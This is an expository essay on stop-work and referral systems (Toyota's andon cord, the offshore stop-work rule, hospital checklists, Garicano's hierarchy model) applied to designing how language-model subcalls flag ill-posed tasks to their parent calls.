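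The best evidence that training can save lives comes from a 2010 study of hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Julia Neily and her colleagues compared 74 hospitals whose surgical teams had completed a training program with 34 that hadn't yet started. Deaths after surgery fell by 18% in the first group and by 7% in the second. The program taught staff to challenge one another, but it also introduced checklists and briefings before operations, and the hospitals weren't assigned at random. The benefit might come mostly from the briefings, in which somebody asks every member of the team for concerns, so a nurse doesn't need to interrupt a surgeon to raise one.

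The case for training juniors to speak up is weaker than that for changing what seniors do. When the surgeon invited questions, 82% of students asked them without any special training, while a workshop for experienced doctors had no measurable effect.

### Making the parent answer a flag

In a tree of subcalls, a flag is a message a child returns to report a problem with its task. A child that returns an answer with a flag attached is like the engineer who said "Not enough" and then worked out the landing weight. The parent can use the number and drop the objection, so the level above sees only the number. A better script for the child can't solve this, because the child's one reply ends its work and it remembers nothing, so it can't object again.

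The program that runs the tree could refuse to accept the parent's answer until the parent has dealt with every flag. The parent would have to change the task and send it again, explain why the flag doesn't matter, or include the flag in its own reply. If the committee's parent received "This trial had no placebo group" along with figures for the patients on drug A, it would have to correct the heading or say why it was keeping it. The parent might still reject a good objection, but whoever checks the work could see its reason.

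The program would also have to count the challenges, since no child can. If the parent resends the same request unchanged and a second child returns the same flag, the second flag adds little evidence that the task is faulty, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. But it does show that the parent hasn't answered the objection, and the program could then send the flag to the parent's own parent.

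## The authority to stop work

A first officer who doubts the captain has to judge each time whether the doubt is worth voicing. Workers on a Toyota assembly line mostly don't have to, because signaling a problem is one of their duties. Many dangerous industries instead give workers a right to halt the job and let them decide whether to use it.

### One pull of the cord

Toyota workers signal a problem with a cord or button that lights the andon, a board above the line. They can do this without hesitating only if they know what counts as a problem, and Toyota defines that in detail. *Decoding the DNA of the Toyota Production System* (Spear and Bowen, 1999) describes how workers in Georgetown, Kentucky, installed the right front seat of a Camry. The job had seven tasks in a set order and took 55 seconds, and marks on the floor divided the work area into tenths. A worker passing the sixth mark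 was 33 seconds into the job. If he was still on the fourth task, which should have ended at 31 seconds, he and his team leader could both see that he was behind.

Toyota described the next steps in a 1992 booklet, which LeanBlog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes. Together with other accounts, it gives this sequence:

1. The worker pulls the cord. A lamp lights up on the board and shows which station needs help.
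2. The line keeps moving while the team leader hurries to the station.
3. The two of them try to solve the problem before the line reaches a fixed position. If they succeed, the worker pulls the cord again to cancel the alert.
4. If they don't, the line stops at the fixed position.
5. They look for the cause, then change the job or retrain the worker so that the problem doesn't recur.

The delay gives the leader time to help and lets the line halt when everyone else is at the same point in their own job. Without it, the line could stop while other workers had bolts half tightened. Toyota's own descriptions sometimes omit the delay. Toyota UK's *Andon* states that the alert automatically halts production, but when a reader questioned this, the company replied that the leader first gets some time to deal with the problem.

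In the Los Angeles Times' *State's Two Car Plants* (1990), a reporter watched a woman install seat belts at a plant in Fremont, California, that Toyota ran jointly with General Motors. She kept drifting past the yellow line where she should have finished, so she pulled the cord and her team leader helped. She caught up, then fell behind again, but never by enough to stop the line. The help kept the cars moving, but the fact that she fell behind again suggests that the job itself was too long for one person, which is why the fifth step matters.

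Spear and Bowen found that two features of the procedure surprised managers from other companies. First, workers must ask for help at once. If they try to solve the problem themselves first, as many managers want, they start deciding which problems are big enough to report, and by the time they report one, the evidence of its cause may be gone. Second, help comes from one named person instead of whoever is free, on the principle that "when something is everyone's problem it becomes no one's problem."

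If the named helper can't solve the problem, she turns to a named helper of her own. In some plants this chain has three to five links and ends with the plant manager. If help takes longer than the worker's 55 seconds, the arrangement is considered faulty. The signal may have been ambiguous, or the helper may have been too busy or not skilled enough.

For every job on the line, Toyota's managers have in effect already weighed the likely rework against the time a question takes, so the worker only has to notice that something isn't as specified.

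### Fremont, Van Nuys and Dearborn

General Motors closed its Fremont plant in 1982, and two years later it reopened as a joint venture with Toyota. John Shook, whom Toyota hired to help set it up, describes the planning in *How to Change a Culture* (MIT Sloan Management Review). GM managers asked whether Toyota really meant to give these workers, who had a terrible reputation, the right to stop the line. Toyota answered that it meant to give them "the obligation to stop it." An obligation makes stopping the line part of the job, when it might otherwise look like making trouble.

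Shook credits the cord, more than any other practice, with turning GM's worst plant for quality into its best within a year. He says the workers were exactly the same people, but the Los Angeles Times reported that about 75% were former GM workers. It also reported absenteeism of 6%, while Shook remembers a steady 2%. Many of the workers had spent two years unemployed and now had a no-layoff policy, so they had other reasons to make the plant succeed.

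GM tried to copy the system at its plant in Van Nuys, near Los Angeles. Workers there got teams, electric boards, chimes and the power to stop the line. A few months later the plant manager sent a letter scolding them for stopping it so often. Another time, the plant ran out of panels for one side of the car, and a welder watched a supervisor spend 20 minutes trying to hammer a panel for the other side into place. At Fremont, 85% of cars over 13 months passed final inspection without repairs. A leaked audit put the figure for Van Nuys at about 35% in one month of 1989. The plants built different cars, and Fremont had 220 robots to Van Nuys's 24, so the cord can't explain the whole gap. The letter is better evidence of what went wrong with the cord, because workers learned from it that stopping the line would annoy the manager.

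Workers at Toyota's Georgetown plant pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while those at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it twice a week, according to a BBC report retold in LeanBlog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007). People usually quote these figures, but nobody seems to have published a count from either plant. The plants may have differed in size and in what they counted as a pull, but neither difference is likely to account for a factor of a thousand. The Ford plant is also unlikely to have had a thousand times fewer problems.

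A badly designed stop can also discourage people who want to use it. At a Detroit plant in 1995, Shook saw a worker attach the wrong part to a car and notice too late. The only signal was a red button about 30 paces away, which would have shut down the whole line at once. The worker let the car go. At Fremont he could have pulled a cord, and the line would probably have kept moving while someone helped him.

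Another common failure, according to LeanBlog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026), is to install the cord but leave supervisors too busy to answer it.

### The offshore rule after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, the Macondo well blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. Three years later the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which regulates offshore drilling in US waters, added stop-work authority to its requirements in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013). The current text is in eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, the online edition of the federal regulations. Its main requirements are these:

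- Everyone on the facility, including contractors, has the authority and the responsibility to stop work or decline a task when there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm.
- Anyone who receives a notice to stop must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the work must see that it stops in an orderly and safe way.
- Work may resume only when one designated person, who holds "ultimate work authority," decides that the danger has passed or never existed. Someone must document the decision in writing as soon as practicable.
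- Operators must explain the procedure to new staff and review it at every safety meeting.

Whether a stop was mistaken or justified, it ends with a decision to resume, and the rule forbids reprisals. Unlike Toyota's procedure, the rule doesn't require anyone to come within a set time, and its stop-work section doesn't require anyone to look for the cause.

The rule also leaves drillers with a harder judgment than seat installers, who can see a mark on the floor. A driller has to decide whether a condition "could reasonably be expected" to cause death. Other procedures can make that decision easier or harder. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Barriers to Effective Worker Empowerment* (2018), Donald Holmstrom, a former official of the US Chemical Safety Board, said that procedures at Macondo often didn't specify what result would count as a failed test. The right to stop work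 is of little use to a crew that hasn't been told what counts as a failure.

In a survey shortly before the blowout, only 46.3% of participants felt that they could report their own risky mistakes without reprisal. The survey was about reporting mistakes and predates the rule, so it isn't evidence of how often people have used the new authority. The Chemical Safety Board wanted workers to be able to bring in the regulator if a stop was still in dispute. Under the rule, a worker can report unsafe conditions, but the person with ultimate work authority can still restart the job in the meantime.

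### Why some crews stop work every day

For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They found that stopping depended on the circumstances as well as on the worker's willingness. Workers worried about how others would respond, whether people would believe them and whether they might lose their jobs. A written policy helped because they could cite it as the reason for stopping. Greenshields (2017) conducted six interviews in western Canada for a master's thesis, *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, and also found a gap between what companies say about stop-work schemes and how the schemes operate.

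*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes a different pattern at a water utility, where one of the researchers spent three months and rode along with six repair crews. A dispatch office sent the crews to leaks and burst pipes, and they often handed jobs back. Workers who drove out alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs. Crews stopped a job on more than half the days he observed, usually because another crew had better tools or more people, or because the job would outlast their shift. They told the dispatcher what the job needed and didn't have to justify the decision.

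Many of these jobs were ill-posed because they came from members of the public who had seen water in the road and didn't know what they were looking at. Some descriptions were so vague that both the dispatcher and the crew expected the first visit only to establish what the job was, and the crew normally handed it back.

Safety checklists, by contrast, led to a stop in only one of the jobs the researcher saw. That job turned out to be inside a rail corridor, and the worker called to say it needed a rail observer. Workers thought no crew could meet other items on the checklists. Handing back the job would only have sent a second crew into the same conditions, so they carried on. They were also less willing to stop when customers had no water, or when they had already dug a hole that someone would have to fill or leave open.

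The researchers suggest that organizations should focus less on assertiveness training and more on giving workers another way to get the job done. That fits their observations, but they counted any unfinished job as a stop, and most of these stops were for convenience or efficiency. A crew that hands over a leak to another crew every day might still hesitate to shut down a dangerous operation. A drilling rig also has no second crew nearby to take over the job.

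### A hospital checklist with a stop built in

In 2006, Peter Pronovost and his colleagues reported on a program in 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, to prevent infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors insert into large veins. The program used a checklist of five practices, including washing hands and cleaning the skin with a particular antiseptic. Except in emergencies, staff were to stop a colleague who skipped one. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of central line use to zero within three months. The average, which a few units with high rates can pull up, fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after about a year and a half.

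This stop resembles Toyota's more than the offshore version, because a nurse who halts a doctor can point to a missing step without having to dispute the doctor's judgment. But the program also gave units carts stocked with the right supplies and regular figures on their own infections, and it had no control group. Infections also fell when hospitals in England adopted a similar program, but the researchers concluded that much of the fall was probably part of a wider trend.

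### Five design choices

| | Toyota's line | Offshore rule | Water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop | The worker at the station | Everyone on the facility | The crew on the job |
| What stops | The line, if the problem is unsolved at the fixed position | The dangerous work, immediately | That crew's attempt at the job |
| Who must come | A named team leader | The holder of ultimate work authority decides on restarting | Another crew, through the dispatcher |
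| How soon | Within about a minute | No set time | When a suitable crew is free |
| If the worker was wrong | The leader clears the alert | Work resumes, without reprisal | Nobody asks for a justification |

How readily workers should call a stop depends on whether the call halts work immediately. Most pulls at Toyota never stop the line, as LeanBlog (2026) explains, so Toyota can let workers pull the cord for small problems and false alarms. If every one of Georgetown's 2,000 weekly pulls had stopped a single line for a minute, that line would have lost 33 hours of production a week, and managers would soon have written letters like the one at Van Nuys. The offshore rule halts work immediately, which is right when people might die, so it sets a much higher threshold.

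Tolerance for a worker who was wrong also has limits. Toyota's trainers asked "why" five times to find the cause of a problem, whereas GM's staff were used to asking "who." But Shook says the trainers loudly called out someone who kept making the same mistake.

### What a subcall can stop

A child in a tree of subcalls can attach a warning to its answer, which leaves the parent free to continue, or it can try to block the parent until the problem is settled. The offshore rule's distinction between declining a task and stopping work helps here. Any child can decline by returning its objection with no answer. The parent then doesn't receive a bad number, but it can still guess the number or carry on without it. To stop the parent, the child needs the program that runs the tree to recognize its flag and hold the parent's work.

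Whether to block depends on what the parent would do with a mere warning. Let $p$ be the chance that the objection is right, $a$ the chance that the parent would act on a warning, $R$ the number of calls needed to redo everything built on the bad answer, and $b$ the number of extra calls it takes to settle a blocked request. Blocking is worthwhile when

$$p \times (1-a) \times R > b$$

Suppose the objection has a 30% chance of being right, the parent acts on half the warnings it gets, a bad answer would spoil 100 calls, and settling a block takes 5 calls. Blocking would then save 15 more calls on average than a warning would, which is worth the 5 it takes. If the parent acted on 95% of warnings, blocking would save only 1.5 more calls, and a warning would be the better choice. A child can't know most of these numbers, so whoever designs the tree should set the threshold, as Toyota does for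 its workers.

The worker needs to withhold a figure for only one of the hospital committee's three requests, the one about the placebo group. For the requests about prices and side effects, a warning is enough, provided that somebody has to read it.

The program should hold only the parent that has to deal with a flag, and only when that parent tries to send its own reply. If the whole tree halted for each of a million flags and each took one second to settle, the halts would add up to more than eleven days. The attempt to reply works like Toyota's fixed position. Until then the parent could continue with its other subquestions, except any that relied on the faulty answer.

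Toyota's rule about asking at once applies to the child too, so it should return a flag before using any of its call budget. Like the water crews, it should also tell the parent what the job needs, for example "send the trial report" or "ask about the patients on drug A." If the obstacle would stop any other copy too, handing the task back achieves little, so the child should return what it can and note the obstacle.

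Nobody can punish a stateless child agent for a mistaken flag, but developers can penalize mistaken flags when they train the model. If they mark down every flag that turns out to be unnecessary, they will have the same effect as the Van Nuys manager's letter, and later copies will learn to keep quiet. If they never penalize flags, the model may learn to hand back hard questions instead of answering them. A small penalty for a wrong flag and a much larger one for a bad answer given without a flag would keep it worthwhile for the model to object.

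## Referring problems upward and the limits of managers' attention

If developers reward models for objecting, parents will receive more objections, and each one takes some of the parent's attention. Human managers face the same problem with questions from their staff. A hierarchy can be seen as a way to ration the time of the people at the top, with workers handling ordinary cases themselves and referring exceptions upward.

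The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor set out what he called the exception principle in *Shop Management* (1911). He described the manager of a large business "swamped at his desk with an ocean of letters and reports," who initials each one because he thinks this keeps him in touch. Taylor wanted managers to receive only short reports that compared results with past averages or a standard. An assistant would read even these first and point out the especially good and bad exceptions. Taylor's aim was to free the manager to consider broad questions of policy and judge the important people under him.

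An assistant can spot an exception only by comparing work with some standard. Suppose a committee is deciding about children, and a pharmacist hands in a complete and punctual list of side effects in adults. The list will look like every other good list, so no assistant will flag it for the chair. Taylor's principle helps a manager find work that was done badly, but it is little help in finding well-done work that shouldn't have been assigned.

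### What organizations do when the top is overloaded

Galbraith's *Organization Design* (1974) uses Herbert Simon's work on the limits of human thinking to explain why organizations take different forms. When work is predictable, managers can write rules in advance, and workers refer few cases to them. The more uncertain the work is, the more decisions people must make while doing it, and the more cases fall outside the rules. Managers can handle these cases one at a time, but when there are too many, the people below them have to wait for decisions.

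Galbraith's remedies either reduce the number of cases that need referring or increase the organization's capacity to handle them. He named two of each kind, and the hospital could use any of them:

- Slack resources, which reduce referrals by asking less of everyone. The committee could put off its decision for a month.
- Self-contained tasks, which also reduce referrals. One pharmacist could take on the whole comparison of drugs A and B, so that she would know what each part was for.
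- Vertical information systems, which increase capacity. The hospital could keep a price database that always gives the cost per patient.
- Lateral relations, which increase capacity by letting people settle matters without going through a superior. The three members of staff could talk to one another.

An organization that chooses none of these gets slack anyway, in the form of missed deadlines and lower standards.

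Galbraith was mainly concerned with missing information. Daft and Lengel (1986) added equivocality, which means that people interpret a situation in conflicting ways and may not know what to ask. More data doesn't help with that. A better database would deliver the same prices faster, but somebody would still have to decide what the committee means by "cheaper," which is easier in a conversation than in a report.

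### How many workers one manager can serve

Luis Garicano turned management by exception into an economic model in 2000. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) sets out a simple version with one layer of managers. Each worker faces one problem per period. Problems are numbered from the most common to the rarest, and $F(z)$ is the share of problems with numbers up to $z$. A worker who has learned to solve problems up to $z_0$ solves a share $F(z_0)$ of them alone and refers the remaining $1-F(z_0)$ to the manager, who spends a fraction $h$ of a period on each.

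With $n$ workers, the manager receives $n \times (1-F(z_0))$ problems per period, which take up $h \times n \times (1-F(z_0))$ of her time. She has only one period to spend, so the largest team she can serve is

$$n = \frac{1}{h \times (1-F(z_0))}$$

Suppose the period is an eight-hour day and each referral takes two hours, so that $h = 0.25$. If workers refer 20% of their problems, one manager can serve 1 / (0.25 × 0.2) = 20 workers. If vague assignments raise the share to 40%, she can serve only 10.

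If she keeps all 20 workers, they send her eight problems a day and she can handle four. After ten days, 40 problems are waiting, which is another ten days' work. Even at the original 20%, a team of 20 doesn't run smoothly, because the formula uses averages. If each worker independently has a 20% chance of needing help, more than four will need it on about 37% of days, and on average the manager has no spare time to catch up. With 16 workers, this happens on about 20% of days, and she can clear the backlog on quieter days.

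Garicano also showed why workers should learn the common problems and managers the rare ones. Suppose a worker has learned a problem that comes up 5% of the time, and the manager has learned one that comes up 20% of the time. If they swap, the total amount of learning stays the same, but the worker refers 15 fewer problems per hundred. An organization can add more layers in the same way, each smaller than the one below and handling rarer problems.

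### Questions about the assignment itself

The model takes the arrival of problems as given, but in the hospital the chair writes them and so can affect how many come back. A question about an assignment may also take less time than a technical one. If the extra 20% of referrals in the example are half-hour questions about what the manager meant, each worker takes up half an hour of her day on average, and she can serve 16 workers instead of 10. She would still save time by preventing those questions if that took less than six extra minutes per assignment.

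In Garicano's model, all the time a referral takes is the manager's, even when she doesn't know the answer. Suppose 1,000 workers each get one assignment a day, and one assignment in a hundred depends on something that only the director knows. At half an hour each, the ten questions take five hours of the director's day and up to five more at every layer they pass through. Garicano's workers refer problems up layer by layer because they can't tell who has the solution. He argues that when it's easy to tell, people go straight to the right expert, as they go to an electrician about wiring. The right person to ask what a request means is usually whoever wrote it, so sending the question through every layer wastes time.

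Garicano's model also leaves out learning, since the same problem practically never comes up twice in it, but real questions about assignments often repeat. If the chair tells one pharmacist that "cheaper" means the cost per patient, and the hospital writes this down, nobody needs to ask again.

The model's most important assumption for ill-posed tasks is that workers know when they haven't solved a problem, even if they have no idea who can. Workers in the model also ask for help whenever they need it, without fear of looking foolish. But a worker who gets the placebo request may produce figures under the wrong heading and believe the job is done.

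Suppose that vague assignments leave workers unable to do 40% of their work correctly, but they notice only half of these cases. A manager with 20 workers receives four referrals a day, the same number as if the assignments were clear, and four other pieces of work come back wrong. She can't tell from her workload whether the assignments are vague. The formula gives 20 as the right team size in both cases because it includes only the problems that reach her.

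### Evidence from firms

Most tests of the model concern wages and the number of layers. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg review a study by Lorenzo Caliendo and colleagues, who used over 550,000 yearly records of French manufacturing firms from 2002 to 2007. Firms with a single layer paid an average of €27 an hour, while firms with two layers paid €18 in the bottom layer and €31 in the top. When a firm added a layer, average pay fell in all its existing layers, and when it grew without adding one, their pay rose. That fits the model, since a firm that hires experts for hard problems needs its other workers to know less. But the researchers inferred knowledge from wages and had no record of who asked whom for help.

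Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, came closer to testing referral itself. They point out that ambassadors once had to make grave decisions alone because messages home took so long, but can now ask their ministry. Nurses, meanwhile, can now diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor, because they can look up what they need. Workers should therefore make more decisions themselves when technology makes information easier to get, and refer more decisions upward when it makes asking easier.

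The researchers surveyed manufacturing firms in the United States and Europe. Plant managers had more freedom over hiring, investment and new products if their firm used enterprise resource planning software, which brings a company's records together in one system. They had less freedom if the firm used an intranet, an internal network that makes it easier to consult headquarters. On the factory floor, computer-aided design and manufacturing tools were associated with more freedom for workers and larger teams for plant managers. Intranets were associated with less freedom for workers, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

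The effects on plant managers were small. A 60% increase in intranet use went with a drop of 0.04 standard deviations in their freedom, though the researchers consider this substantial because it matches the effect of a 38% fall in the share of employees with degrees. Because firms choose their own software, some other feature of a firm could explain both its software and its organization. The researchers therefore used distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading planning software began. Firms farther away were less likely to use that company's product but no less likely to use its rivals', which suggests that distance didn't just reflect some other difference between firms. This method gave a larger but imprecise estimate of the effect of planning software.

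The researchers found no clear effect of intranets on the size of a plant manager's team, and the model suggests why there might be none. Suppose a better network halves the time a referral takes, from two hours to one. If workers refer 20% of their problems, one manager could then serve 40 workers instead of 20. But since referrals now take less time, the firm may spend less on training and let workers refer 40%, and the manager could again serve only 20. Making it easier to ask for help therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the demands on managers' time.

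### Midwives on a busy day

In Garicano's model, workers refer the same share of problems on quiet days as on busy ones. The same is true of gatekeepers in most economic models, including the one in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003). In that model, a gatekeeper makes a first diagnosis and then either tries to treat the customer or calls in a specialist. The gatekeeper's treatment is less likely to work on harder cases.

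In *Gatekeepers at Work*, Freeman, Savva and Scholtes (2016) tested whether referrals stay constant, using records of 16,355 births over five years at a British maternity hospital. A midwife looks after the mother and decides with her whether to call a doctor, who might use instruments or perform an emergency cesarean. Eight or nine midwives are usually on duty, and they earn a fixed salary, so they have no financial reason to prefer one kind of delivery.

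The researchers compared very quiet periods, with about 0.4 patients per midwife, with very busy ones, with 1.9. In busy periods, mothers given drugs to induce labor were about 14% more likely to have a doctor deliver the baby. Mothers whose labor had started naturally were 29% less likely to get an epidural, a form of pain relief that takes a lot of staff time. These differences were as large as those for major medical risk factors such as diabetes. The researchers adjusted statistically for possible differences between patients at busy and quiet times, but the results come from one hospital.

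In the earlier example, a 14% rise in referrals would cut the number of workers a manager can serve from 20 to between 17 and 18, and the rise would come when the workers were busiest. The fall in epidurals may be as relevant to ill-posed tasks. Overworked midwives referred hard cases upward and gave easy ones less attention. A misguided request usually looks like an easy case, so a busy pharmacist may well answer it without asking what it is for.

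Managers also behave differently when they are busy. Freeman and colleagues cite research showing that when an intensive care unit is fuller, emergency patients are less likely to get a bed and existing patients are more likely to leave early. Patients turned away or moved out early were more likely to need a costly readmission. A referral that a busy manager dismisses may likewise return later as a worse problem.

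### AI as a worker and as a manager

Bloom and colleagues extend the basic model to automation. A machine takes over the most routine tasks, the worker keeps the moderately difficult ones, and the manager still handles the exceptions. Suppose that each job consists of 100 tasks and that the worker used to do 80 and refer 20 to her manager. If a machine takes over 60 of the worker's tasks, she has 20 left and can take on four times as many jobs. She then refers four times as many tasks, so a manager who could serve 20 workers can now serve only 5. Their model doesn't include the extra jobs, and the manager's share of each job stays the same in it.

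In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), the economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs add AI agents to a version of Garicano's model of hierarchy, as workers, problem solvers or both. If the agents can work on their own but know relatively little, people move into solving problems the agents can't, and firms become smaller and less productive. If the agents know a great deal, people move toward routine work with AI help, and firms become larger and more productive. Agents that can only assist people benefit the least knowledgeable workers most, while agents that can work alone favor the most knowledgeable and lead to higher total output.

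The result for agents that know little follows from the formula, because a worker who refers more problems takes up more of a manager's time. But it depends on the agent recognizing when it can't solve a problem. An agent that confidently answered such problems instead of referring them would take up little of its human manager's time but give many wrong answers.

### The parent's attention

In a tree of human workers, time is the scarce resource. In Ought's thought experiment, a person has 15 minutes and can delegate 100 tasks. Reading the answers at 5 seconds each would leave 400 seconds for everything else, and ten flagged problems that take 40 seconds each to settle would use all of it.

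A language model's equivalent limit is its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Suppose a parent has room for 40,000 words of replies and fills it by sending out 100 requests that each get a 400-word answer. If 20 of the children answer the wrong question, their replies waste 8,000 words. If those 20 each flag the problem in 50 words instead, they use 1,000 words, and the parent has room for most of the corrected answers. For a single parent, short flags save attention as long as they replace the faulty answers.

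Overload is more likely higher up, when parents pass on flags they can't settle. In the same ten-level HCH tree, suppose one subquestion in a thousand is ill-posed, every ill-posed subquestion produces a flag, and each parent passes on a share $u$ of the flags it receives. Each level has ten times as many subquestions as the level above it, but its flags must pass through one more parent, which passes on only a share $u$ of them. The number of flags that reach the top from each level is therefore $10u$ times the number from the level above it. If parents pass on 5% of their flags, the person at the top will probably never see one. At 20% about five arrive, and at 50% about 4,900. To keep this number from growing without limit as the tree gets deeper, parents with ten children each must settle more than nine flags in ten themselves.

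The simplest filter designers could also use to protect the parent is a threshold, so that a child returns a flag only when a mistake is likely enough or would do enough harm. But each child can judge only its own piece. If ten children receive requests that all use the word "cheaper," each may decide that a small doubt about one price isn't worth mentioning, although the same misreading would spoil all ten answers. Toyota doesn't leave this judgment to its workers, who are expected to pull the cord as soon as they notice a problem.

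With batching, the program holds flags back and shows them to the parent together. The parent could then see that ten children were confused by the same word, and fix it once. By then, however, it might already have sent out another round of requests with the same mistake, or built on the answers it had. Batching therefore suits requests that go out at the same time, but not a chain in which each question depends on the last answer.

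Taylor's assistant suggests a third filter, an extra subcall that reads all the flags and summarizes them for the parent. Some hospitals filter patients in a similar way. Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes (2021), in *Gatekeeping, fast and slow*, studied over 300,000 visits to an emergency department that sent 9.9% of its patients to a separate unit for a second look before deciding whether to admit them. In a tree, the extra reader could merge duplicates and discard plainly mistaken flags. But it could also turn "this trial had no placebo group" into "one child couldn't find the placebo figures," which would lead the parent to send another child to look for them. The reader needs to be told what the parent is trying to do, because "tell me about any important problems" is itself an underspecified request. As a safeguard, the program could keep the original flags and show the parent a few at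 random beside the summary, so that a parent that found the placebo flag there would have reason to read the rest.

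## How a subcall can question its task

The summary "one child couldn't find the placebo figures" misleads the parent because it presents a fact about the trial as a fact about the child. The same confusion can arise without a summarizer if the child has no way to tell the parent which of the two it means. How clearly a child can object depends on its return channel, which is everything it can send back to its parent, including messages other than an answer. Designers can widen this channel in several steps.

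### An answer slot that can hold a failure

In the simplest design, the child replies only once, but it can use that reply to say it failed. Vaniver suggested this in the comments on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH*. In his example, Hugh splits a mathematical conjecture into three smaller claims and a copy of him works on each. The copies split their claims further and get back proofs, disproofs and undecided cases. They then either draw a conclusion or send out more questions.

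An undecided case is useful in mathematics because the claim is usually clear, so a parent can split it again or try another route. Doing that with the hospital's price request would be a mistake. If the child replies only that it couldn't make progress on whether drug B is cheaper, the parent may split the question by asking what a dose of each drug costs. It will then conclude that A is cheaper without knowing that it has chosen cost per dose as the measure.

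Vaniver also suggested sending information down the tree. Each question could carry the number of times it has been divided, or the whole chain of questions above it, which programmers call a stack trace. This lets a copy notice when the questions have gone in a circle. Suppose the child asks a copy "What does the committee mean by cheaper?", that copy asks "How do hospitals compare drug prices?", and a third asks "Is B cheaper?" as a test case. Each question looks reasonable to the copy that receives it, and only the chain shows that the third has already been asked.

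### Typed replies

A typed reply has a label showing what kind of message it is. Five labels would cover most of what a child needs to tell its parent.

| Label | Example from the hospital | What the parent does next |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | "A full course of B costs €40." | Uses the answer |
| Needs information | "Per dose, per course or per patient?" | Supplies it and calls again |
| Premise false | "The trial had no placebo group. Half the patients took A." | Corrects its own notes, then decides what it still needs to know |
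| Better question proposed | "Shall I list side effects in children instead?" | Accepts, or explains why not |
| Budget exhausted | "I checked six of the ten reference books." | Sends more budget, or treats the list as partial |

The labels are useful because they call for different next steps. A program can also act on them without understanding the text. For example, it could refuse to copy a reply labeled "premise false" into a table of placebo results, but it would probably miss the same correction in the middle of a paragraph.

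A child should be able to combine labels, such as by returning all three prices with a question. It may also choose the wrong label. A child with only one page of the trial report may find no placebo and return "premise false" when it should return "needs information" and ask for the other pages. Ought's placebo program made this mistake with 14 trials when it had only one paragraph of each report. A child that returns "premise false" should therefore list what it read.

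Labels also need to mean the same thing throughout the tree. Parent and child are copies, so they will probably agree on the obvious cases, but they can't consult each other about the rest. Alignment researchers have described a version of HCH in which a research team writes a manual on splitting and answering questions, tests how people use it, and has every worker follow it. If a child is asked for a comparison but not given a measure, such a manual could require it to return the result for every measure it can compute. The manual could also specify how likely a misreading must be before the child mentions it.

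In an extreme version of the same idea, a lookup table replaces the worker. The team writes out 100 million questions in advance, with the subquestions for each and some simple code to combine the answers. A person following a manual can read past a typing error, but the table has no entry for "Is B cheeper?" unless somebody added one. The team could add misspelled versions and many sanity checks, but it would have to think of each kind of mistake first. A manual has a milder form of this weakness. If it gives bad advice about one kind of question, every copy of the worker will follow that advice.

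### Repeating the call with the transcript

The label "needs information" may seem to require a child that waits for an answer. A stateless child can manage without waiting:

1. The parent sends "Is B cheaper?" with the price list.
2. The child returns "Per dose, per course or per patient?" and is finished.
3. The parent makes a new call containing the original request, the child's question and its own answer, "Per patient, including the blood test."
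4. A new child, which remembers nothing of the first call, reads all of this and replies that A is cheaper, at €63 against €70.

Let $Q$ be the request, and let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the child's $i$th question and the parent's answer to it. The child's next reply is then

$$x_{i+1} = f(Q, x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_i, y_i)$$

A stateless child can hold a conversation if each new call includes the whole transcript, which must fit into one message. It would then have the same conversation as a worker that remembered only the messages. Chatbots already work like this, since the model typically receives the whole conversation again before each reply.

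The child pays for this by rereading. If the request is $q$ tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and each exchange adds $r$ tokens, then $m$ exchanges take $m+1$ calls. The first call reads $q$ tokens, the second reads $q+r$, and so on up to $q+mr$. The total is

$$(m+1)q + r\,\frac{m(m+1)}{2}$$

If a request is 500 tokens long, each exchange adds 200, and every call rereads the whole conversation, then three exchanges take four calls, which read 500, 700, 900 and 1,100 tokens, or 3,200 in all. A worker that remembered the earlier text would read only 1,100. With ten exchanges, the totals are 16,500 tokens with rereading and 2,500 without. Software can reduce the difference by storing the results of processing earlier text. If rereading a token took a tenth as much computation as reading a new one, three exchanges would take as much as reading 1,310 new tokens.

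The message limit matters more in trees that keep messages short. If a child can read at most 2,000 tokens, it has room for the request and seven exchanges. After that, somebody has to summarize the transcript and may leave out the detail that settled an earlier question.

The transcript also contains only what the child sent. If the first child read a 20,000-token trial report before asking its question, every later child must read it again, so three exchanges would use 80,000 tokens just for reading the report. The child can avoid this by returning notes with its question, such as "The report has no placebo group; the figures for A are on page 6." Ought discusses a similar problem, in which one worker starts a task and another takes over when the answers to its subquestions arrive. The second worker loses whatever the first was thinking, but Ought considers this probably acceptable if the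 first can leave notes in the workspace.

The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, adopted nearly the same scheme in July 2026. Under the protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), a server (the program that provides the tool) can end a request by returning a result marked "input required." The result can contain questions and a string that only the server understands. The client gathers the answers, from its user or another source, and sends the original request again with the answers and the string attached. This second request contains everything the server needs.

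In earlier versions, a server could interrupt its work to send the client a request. The new scheme lets an operator run many copies of a server without giving them shared storage or making sure each client always reaches the same copy. The string in the new scheme serves the same purpose as the child's notes.

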